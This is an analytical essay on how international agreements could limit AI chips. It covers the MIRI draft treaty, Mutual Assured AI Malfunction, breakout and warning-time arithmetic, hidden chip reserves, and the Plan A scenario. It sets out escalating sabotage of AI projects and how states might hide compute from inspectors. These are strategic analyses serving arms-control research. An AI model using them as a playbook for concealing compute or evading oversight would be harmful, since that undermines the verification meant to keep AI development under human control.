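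### What the MIRI draft provides

The MIRI draft has short deadlines because its authors expect AI projects to move fast. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the agreement's Executive Council ordered a challenge inspection, the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

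On paper, inspectors could therefore be inside a suspicious building about six days after a complaint, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision on a challenge inspection, which requires consensus. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Snapback avoided this kind of deadlock over sanctions. A similar rule for chips could let an inspection go ahead unless both governments voted against it, although either could then use inspections to harass the other.

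The Council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions. The draft also authorizes "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centers. One country's veto could not block these actions. Any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act, and the Council would review the action afterward. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try milder measures. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop.

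The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation. It is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed government keeping that promise after a rival had bombed its data center. Scher and colleagues include these powers in the text because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. This is close to Iklé's view, though governments may be unwilling to use a power to attack even when it is written down.

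A country could leave the agreement by giving 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to break out would be unlikely to comply, but its refusal would be an obvious warning. The notice period is useful mainly if the other parties are prepared to act on a refusal at once.

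### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that deterrence of this kind already exists without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. Each state should therefore expect such a project to fail and have less reason to start one.

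*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly serious attacks that a rival can make on an AI project. Spies first learn what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers then corrupt its data, damage the model's weights or make its chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, the rival can openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center or its power plant, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

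Hendrycks and colleagues think defending against all this is impractical. Data centers above ground can't currently be protected from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. A large data center normally takes about 15 to 20 months to build, so an underground one would take roughly four to eight years, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. However, a party might have finished an underground site before it signed an agreement.

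Rivals may not observe progress well enough to know when to attack. They would need to know that a project existed, where it was and how close it was to a dangerous result. Electricity use can show that a cluster is running, but not how capable the model is. The project might also advance through a new algorithm that left no outward sign. Rivals would also have to attack before the project copied the finished weights to another site, because destroying the original cluster afterward would not remove the model.

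Analysts failed to recognize Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya, and a state could make the opposite mistake and bomb a data center that was only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this risk by proposing that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on espionage alone. They also suggest that AI systems might check a rival's code and report whether it follows the rules without revealing secrets, though they call this speculative.

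Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on agreements more than it first appears to. "Superintelligence Strategy" dismisses a voluntary moratorium as toothless without verification, but sabotage also requires someone to know what to sabotage. MAIM is fairly convincing for a huge, known data center but much less so for a hidden reserve. The paper suggests that spies could hack Slack or iPhones at most AI companies, but the owner of a hidden reserve would presumably not use either to discuss the project.

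Covert sabotage may also fail to deter because its target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives attackers cover. But a project that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault may repair its machines and try again. The attack then delays the run, while the government behind it does not learn that a rival wants it to stop.

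### One violation caught in time and one caught too late

Suppose two parties each try to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in secret. One has 100,000 H100e in storage and has to convert a factory into a data center, which takes 180 days. The other installed 500,000 H100e at a secret site before signing and needs only 30 days for fault-finding. Assume outsiders discover each project after 90 days, take 30 days to confirm what it is and 60 to decide on a response, and then need another 30 to stop the cluster.

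| | 100,000 H100e in storage | 500,000 H100e already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 180 days | 30 days |
| Training run | 146 days | 30 days |
| Breakout time | 326 days | 60 days |
| Detection | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Warning time | 236 days | −30 days |
| Response time | 120 days | 120 days |
| Response complete | Day 210 | Day 210 |
| Time to spare | 116 days | −150 days |

Outsiders stop the smaller project almost four months before it would have finished. The larger one finishes a month before they discover it, so even an instant response would be too late. A 120-day response could not stop it even if they had discovered it on the first day. A 21-day response would stop it only if they discovered it by day 39.

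The smaller project would probably be detected earlier than the larger one, because converting a factory means installing chillers and generators that satellites can see, whereas the larger project did its construction before the agreement began. The table assumes the same detection date for both, so the difference in warning time could be greater than it suggests.

The result also depends on the target. By day 210 the smaller project has been training for 30 days and has done about 10^26 operations, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. It would have passed that limit about seven hours after starting its run on day 180. The warning time for that limit is therefore only about 90 days, which is shorter than the response time, so a response fast enough to protect an agreement with a high limit would be too slow to protect one with a limit this low.

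### Lengthening the warning time

An agreement can lengthen warning time by making the declared stock slower to misuse. Destroying surplus chips does this far better than sealing them. If a country keeps a million surplus H100e switched off but installed in a working data center, it can expel the inspectors, break the seals and finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. If it has destroyed those chips and has no others, it has to make new ones, and at Huawei's 2026 production rate, restarting the factories and completing the run would take nearly nine months.

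Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, but countries would not have to destroy useful chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this makes breakout time too short. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the agreement eliminated both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They still prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on strong verification and political will to stop a breakout. Their draft also lets the Council cap annual chip production, so that a country can't accumulate a large surplus and then leave the agreement.

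Inspectors could also restrict how fast chips at declared sites exchange data. Many chips can run existing models for users without the fast connections that training needs. To use such a site for a large training run, a country would first have to install more network equipment, which might take weeks and would be easy for resident inspectors to notice. The draft also describes a possible mechanism for the Council to disable chips remotely. This could make the response almost immediate, but the draft estimates that mechanisms secure enough to resist a government would take two to five years to develop.

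Spreading the declared stock across several sites would help less. Splitting a training run across eight sites slows it about as much as losing a third of the computing power, so the 15-day run would take about 22 days. The extra week is useful, but more sites also mean more places to inspect and more targets to disable. Scher and colleagues recommend moving chips into fewer sites, which are easier to monitor and shut down. Concentrating the chips seems better if the other side is willing to act, since it could shorten the response by more than a week. Spreading them would be more useful if the sites were in different countries, because a government that left the agreement could then seize only the chips on its own territory.

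### The "dry tinder" problem

Without the deal in Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The deal holds back software while companies keep adding chips. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous every year. If the deal collapsed, companies or governments could quickly redirect the chips to AI research.

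His concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster still. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* takes from the AI Futures Project's own work the estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes this process about five times faster:

speed-up = 5^n, where n is the number of tenfold increases

Total computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between the pause and 2033, which is two tenfold increases, and another hundredfold by 2040:

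| Year the deal collapses | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625-fold | About 14 hours |

Companies in the scenario can research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could therefore also gain an advantage in software by immediately using all the banned methods. Forethought points out that more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and software for an intelligence explosion as the 2030s went on, and that a single secret explosion might produce superintelligence within a week.

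*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, says the plan relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed. In a comment on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the plan, one of the plan's authors names this and openness about research as the main structure that the plan imposes. The growth in chips is also meant as a defense, because ideas for better algorithms can leak to a covert project but large numbers of chips can't. Holding back algorithms while adding declared chips therefore leaves the covert project further behind.

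That is a good answer to the danger from hidden chips, but Davidson's main worry is about the declared ones. For those, the threat of destruction works only if each side could carry it out quickly enough. In 2033 each side would have about two weeks, which might be enough if inspectors were already on site and leaders had agreed in advance what to do. In 2040 it would have less than a day, so governments would have to let commanders or machines act almost automatically, and a false alarm could destroy the data centers that both economies had come to depend on.

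The paper concedes that a version of Plan A could limit computing power instead of algorithms, and that this would be easier to enforce. It would leave less computing power available for a rapid breakout, but a covert project of any given size would have a larger share of the world's total.

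## How large a hidden reserve would defeat a ceiling

Inspectors could not find every hidden chip, so any agreement would have to tolerate some. Negotiators could use three tests to decide how many. A hidden reserve is too large by a relative test if it is a sizeable fraction of the chips that a rival can use for the same work. It is too large by an absolute test if it could complete a forbidden training run in the time the cheater is willing to wait. It is too large by a temporal test if it could complete the run before other countries stopped it.

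### Applying the three tests

A reserve that is harmless by one test can be far too large by another. Suppose negotiators would tolerate a reserve of up to 5% of the rival's chips, the forbidden run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cheater will wait up to 740 days for it to finish. Suppose also that other countries find the project after 90 days and need another 120 days to stop it.

| Hidden reserve | Rival's usable chips | Relative test | Absolute test | Temporal test |
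|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e at a finished site | 100 million H100e | Tolerable (0.5%) | Too large (29-day run) | Too large (done by day 60) |
| 500,000 H100e in boxes, no site | 100 million H100e | Tolerable (0.5%) | Too large (29-day run) | Tolerable (stopped on day 210, before the site is ready) |
| 10,000 H100e at a finished site | 20,000 H100e | Too large (50%) | Tolerable (four-year run) | Tolerable (stopped on day 210) |

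The relative test suits an agreement meant to stop either side from gaining an advantage. The absolute test suits an agreement meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, since it then hardly matters that the rival has 200 times as many chips. The temporal test matters for both purposes, but only if other governments are willing to act.

If the party will wait 740 days, the smallest dangerous reserve by the absolute test is about 20,000 H100e for this run, but only 40 H100e for a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

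The temporal test gives a different minimum:

smallest dangerous reserve = chip-days needed ÷ (detection time + response time − assembly time)

If the party has a finished site that needs 30 days of fault-finding, it has 180 days left to complete the run's 14.6 million chip-days, which requires about 81,000 H100e. If it has to spend 180 days converting a factory first, it has 30 days left and needs about 490,000. If it has to build on empty land, no reserve is large enough, because the response comes before the chips are running. But if detection takes three years, as it did for Iran's plant at Fordow, a finished site with about 12,000 H100e is enough. Inspectors could therefore make a larger reserve tolerable by finding sites faster, even if they found no more of the chips.

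### Why low ceilings magnify cheating

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, a covert project has 500,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the roughly 100 million that open projects use for AI research. If an agreement instead limited each side to 1 million H100e, the same hidden reserve would equal 50% of the rival's stock.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that the fewer nuclear weapons an agreement leaves, the greater the advantage from a given number of hidden ones, so deep cuts require better inspection than shallow ones. Twenty hidden missiles would hardly matter between countries that each had a thousand, but they could be decisive if both had promised to keep none.

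A low ceiling still helps by slowing a breakout with declared chips. The table shows both effects. The times are for a party that uses its entire declared stock for one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The shortest times are theoretical, because no training run could use that many chips efficiently.

| Ceiling on each side (H100e) | 500,000 hidden H100e as a share | Time for the run on declared chips |
|---|---|---|
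| 100 million | 0.5% | 3.5 hours |
| 10 million | 5% | 1.5 days |
| 1 million | 50% | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 500% | 146 days |

Lowering the ceiling from 100 million H100e to 100,000 would give other countries months to respond to an open violation, but a hidden reserve that was trivial under the higher ceiling would then be five times the size of any legal fleet. To keep hidden chips below 1% of a ceiling of 1 million, inspectors would have to find all but 10,000 H100e of them. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China alone is uncertain by more than a hundred times that amount.

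The relative test also depends on which chips count as "usable". Under an agreement that banned all large training runs, a compliant rival would have no chips doing that work, so even a small covert cluster would be infinitely far ahead by this test. The rival's chips would count only if the rival could switch them to training after discovering the cheating. It would probably need weeks to do so if its chips were in working data centers, and much longer if the agreement had made it destroy them.

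The rival might also lose its declared chips. In Plan A, the United States and China each build data centers where the other can destroy them, and would do so if the deal collapsed. Forethought notes that countries also keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from this destruction, roughly in proportion to their shares before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If these stores held as many chips as the whole world had at the start of 2029, the American part would be 160 million H100e, and a hidden reserve of 500,000 H100e would be only 0.3% of that. If the stores were much smaller, or an attacker found them too, the same reserve could be one of the largest fleets left, even if it had been negligible while the agreement lasted.

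### Militarily significant violations

Arms control negotiators have long accepted that they can't detect every violation. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, explained the usual standard in 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. In his view, verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A few missing missiles would breach the treaty, but they would be militarily significant only if they changed what the Soviet Union could do in a war.

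For AI chips, this standard combines the relative and temporal tests. Plan A seems to follow it without using the term. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario, in which companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their holdings first. Within a year, officials account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100e. They fail to trace about 1% of all the computing power sold, then find half of that with satellite images. For the remaining 0.5%, the two governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

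At 40% utilization, a fleet of 2,800 H100e would need about 14 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so ignoring one such fleet is reasonable if the danger is a run at the scale of today's largest. But the same fleet would pass the MIRI draft's limit in just over ten days. The remaining 0.5% would be about 1.4 million H100e, which is insignificant by the relative test but enough to complete the larger run in about ten days. A government could also combine many small holdings. A hundred companies with 2,700 H100e each would have 270,000 in total, with each company below the threshold.

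Any published threshold shows a cheater how much it can hide safely. It also makes it easier for a party that drifts slightly over its limit to excuse the excess as insignificant. Even a tiny violation may matter as evidence that a government is willing to cheat. An agreement should probably treat every undeclared cluster as a violation that requires an explanation, and military significance should affect only how strong the response is.

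The significance of a hidden reserve is also harder to judge for chips than for missiles. Military planners knew roughly what fifty extra missiles could destroy, but nobody knows what a secret model trained on 50,000 extra chips could do. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could always claim that such a model could do little.

### Would a covert project need a decade?

*Introducing Plan A* reports that a country with 1.5% of its computing power hidden would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate covers the whole path to an intelligence explosion, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be only one step along it.

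One reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, was puzzled that this delay would stretch one year of work to more than ten. If the two governments had not reached a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2031, about a year after the pause takes full effect. Yet the covert Chinese project seemed to need until about 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to build superintelligence.

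The forecasters' answer was that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has far less of it. Two rough rules show how this could stretch one year into many. Gan's economic model assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Applied to the covert project, the square-root rule gives:

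√(100 million ÷ 500,000) = √200 ≈ 14 years for one year of work

The other rule gives much longer times:

| Hidden reserve (H100e) | Open research has | Years per year of open work, square-root rule | Years per year of open work, fivefold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 times as much | 22 | 77 |
| 500,000 | 200 times as much | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 67 times as much | 8 | 19 |
| 2.8 million | 36 times as much | 6 | 12 |

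The first and last rows are the ends of the forecasters' 80% interval for how many chips China could hide, and 1.5 million is their median. Their model is more detailed than either rule, and the covert project doesn't start from nothing or work with fixed methods. Still, the table shows that "more than a decade" depends heavily on how many chips the project has. With the median reserve, "more than a decade" is no longer certain under the square-root rule.

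Comparing the covert project with all 100 million H100e also makes the defenders' position look better than it is. Without a deal, several companies would have divided those chips, and the first to reach superintelligence would have used only its own. If that company had a fifth of the total, it would have 40 times as many chips as the covert project, and the square-root rule would give about six years.

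Another assumption is that chips remain the bottleneck. *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI systems can fully automate AI development, they could create dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It considers two obstacles: a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. It concludes that these would slow progress but have plausible workarounds, since better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient. Both obstacles would slow a covert project more than a large company. But if the argument is right, most of the decade would pass before full automation and very little after it, so outsiders who found the project in its ninth year might have only months left.

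A commenter on Forethought's critique of Plan A objects that computing power is not the only input and that some steps take time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, a thousand times as many chips won't produce it in ten minutes. The commenter used this to question whether superintelligence would follow within a day of the deal collapsing. It also means that a rival's huge advantage in chips matters less than the ratio suggests, so the covert project would not be as far behind.

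The danger from hidden chips also depends on when the deal begins. The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can do the work of AI companies' programmers, and the forecasters consider covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has reached that point. A country that hid chips under a later deal could use them to run AI researchers from the first day.

The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to be slow, and also thinks a project of that size would very likely be discovered. It expects that by 2040, lie detectors and new ways of verifying AI work without revealing secrets will make governments very confident that no such project exists. The covert project would have to succeed before these inspection methods, which nobody has yet built, could expose it. A decade seems a reasonable central estimate for a reserve of 500,000 H100e competing with an enormous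 open industry, but it would be unwise to use it for any other reserve or kind of agreement.

### If governments dismantled the chip industry

Some critics of Plan A would go much further and remove most of the chips. In the same discussion, one of them proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy a large part of the existing chips, the fabs, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. The proposal would also disperse the companies' teams so that their practical knowledge was lost. If the agreement later collapsed, the critic expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again.

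Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot after a dismantling. He imagined a world in 2040 where people have learned to live without much computing and governments are still arguing about how to restart AI safely. The covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow within a few years of that. He didn't think it was obvious how this would turn out.

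The relative test explains his concern. If those 100,000 GPUs are H100s, they amount to 0.1% of the 100 million H100e that do AI research in Plan A, but after a complete dismantling there would be no legal fleet to compare them with. The absolute test gives the same result in both cases. Over ten years, 100,000 H100e could complete about 25 runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the owner could keep them all working.

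The critic was not persuaded. He argued that governments that had just blown up their own lithography machines would be afraid of AI and probably wouldn't want a covert project. He put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it. He also doubted that anyone except the United States or China could hide 100,000 GPUs.

That 70% is a guess, but it isn't far-fetched. If outsiders found hidden projects at the same yearly rate as they found the secret weapons plants in the historical cases, a ten-year project would have about a 77% chance of being discovered. If three more programs escaped notice for 20 years each, the yearly rate would be lower and the chance would drop to about 40%. The claim that neither government would want to cheat is weaker. Another commenter pointed out that each country could still gain power over the other by building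 a more capable AI than the agreement allowed. If the countries feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit and still be tempted to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them, which is true, but an agreement that relied on this would not need inspectors.

Hamamoto's best argument is that a cheater with a secret AI could use the factories, drones and chips that would already exist under Plan A. In a world with few computers and robots, the AI would have to help its owner build these, and other countries would probably notice. Hamamoto says the world in the scenario has 60 billion H100e by 2034, so a party that used a secret AI to seize just 1% of them would gain 600 million, over a thousand times as many as the covert project had. The relative test does not account for this danger because it treats the hidden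 and declared chips as separate, when a party could develop a model on the hidden chips and run it on the declared ones.

Dismantling the industry makes a hidden reserve larger relative to what remains, but leaves its owner less to take over. Which effect matters more depends on whether a superintelligence could do decisive harm from a single building. The critic concedes that an AI able to create an invincible army in a basement would be a disaster whether or not the industry had been dismantled.

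### How better algorithms enlarge a fixed reserve

Better algorithms make a hidden reserve more dangerous without adding a single chip. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the reserve grows in effect:

effective reserve after t years = number of chips × g^t

At a factor of three a year, a reserve does after three years what 27 times as many chips could do at the start. Threefold is the rate that Scher and colleagues and Rahman use, but other estimates are higher. Some put the rate at about sixfold, and the highest put it between 16-fold and 60-fold. The table shows how many chips would be enough after three years for a job that takes 100,000 H100e today:

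| Improvement per year | Improvement over three years | Chips needed after three years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3,700 |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 460 |
| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 24 |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | Less than 1 |

The last row is a good reason not to extend the highest estimates over several years, because a single chip doesn't have the memory to train a large model, whatever the algorithm. Estimates also differ partly because low ones usually cover only improvements in the training method, while high ones can also include better data and what developers learn from a stronger model that somebody else has already built. Such estimates describe how quickly a follower can catch up. A covert project could catch up that fast only while others were ahead of it, and would have to make the discoveries itself if everyone else had stopped.

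It is even less certain how much of this progress would reach a covert project under an agreement. A covert project could read everything that companies have to publish under Plan A, so the forecasters try to slow algorithmic progress. They reason that companies have less incentive to look for better algorithms if they have to share them with competitors. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, has since conceded that transparency would not be enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

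The critic who wants to dismantle the chip industry doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He describes an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become more capable. By the time the American regulator discusses this with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. He would trust governments more to control fabs and GPUs, because they are physical objects.

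Another commenter claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it helps only developers with a lot of computing power. If so, a covert project would benefit from very little of what it read. These views lead to enormously different reserves after ten years, even if everyone starts from the same threefold rate:

| Progress that reaches the covert project | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 10 years |
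|---|---|---|
| All of it, at threefold a year | 27-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Half the normal pace | 5-fold | 240-fold |
| A tenth of the normal pace | 1.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Kokotajlo's example, 10- to 100-fold in ten years | 2- to 4-fold | 10- to 100-fold |

If algorithms improved at half the normal pace, after ten years 500,000 hidden H100e could do the work of about 120 million at the start, which is more than all the chips doing open AI research when the deal began. The open projects would have the same algorithms and many more chips by then, so the reserve would still be tiny by the relative test, even though it would have grown enormously by the absolute test. Better algorithms also shorten the training run needed to reach any given capability, so the reserve would become more dangerous by the temporal test too.

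An agreement that capped chips and let algorithms improve would be more exposed to this than Plan A. One contributor to the discussion favours such a plan and thinks that restricting chip supply could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, because it would also slow research. Forethought leans toward starting with a plan of this kind, since governments could later add chips if they needed them but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. It names leaks to covert projects as one of the main drawbacks. As partial remedies, it suggests that companies could improve their security, prefer algorithms that work only at a large scale, and design their software and chips together so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on anyone else's hardware.

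The last remedy would work well against a reserve of old or smuggled chips, but poorly against a government that had diverted the new chips, which the AI Futures Project expects a competent cheater to do.

### The objection that one algorithm could end it all

The most radical objection to chip limits is that they are pointless because researchers may find an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI runs on modest hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks they will probably find and publish one. He cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects that once somebody develops the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. In that case every reserve would be too large by the absolute test, including those no agreement would try to count.

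The objection is hard to rule out. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the rated speed of one H100. If that is right, human-level intelligence is possible with far less computing power than AI companies use today.

A commenter on Zvi's discussion of Plan A replies that researchers have seldom found a completely new design that worked well with much less computing power than the leading developers were using. The commenter would worry more if Plan A seemed likely to put much more effort into the search. It might, because *Introducing Plan A* describes billions of AI systems, as capable as top human experts, working on how to make AI safe, and the AI Futures Project says that problem is probably impossible to solve without improving algorithms along the way. Inspectors could monitor what those systems did with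 their discoveries, but somebody would still know the results.

The commenter who raised the objection proposed restricting the research itself. Only people with security clearances could do it, spreading the results would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objected that if the laboratories discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would learn of it, and they are the two parties best able to hide chips. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from criminals and small companies, but each government could still use it without the other knowing.

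A sudden breakthrough isn't necessary for a ceiling to fail in this way, since ordinary progress would get there eventually. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100e without registering them. For such a cluster to reach, within 740 days, what now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, algorithms would have to become about 1,200 times more efficient:

14.6 million chip-days ÷ (16 chips × 740 days) ≈ 1,200

This would take about six and a half years at threefold a year, 13 years at half that pace, and four years at sixfold a year. The clusters might still lack the memory for the largest models, but the owner could connect several of them. Negotiators could lower the permitted size as algorithms improved, but they would eventually have to register ordinary computers.
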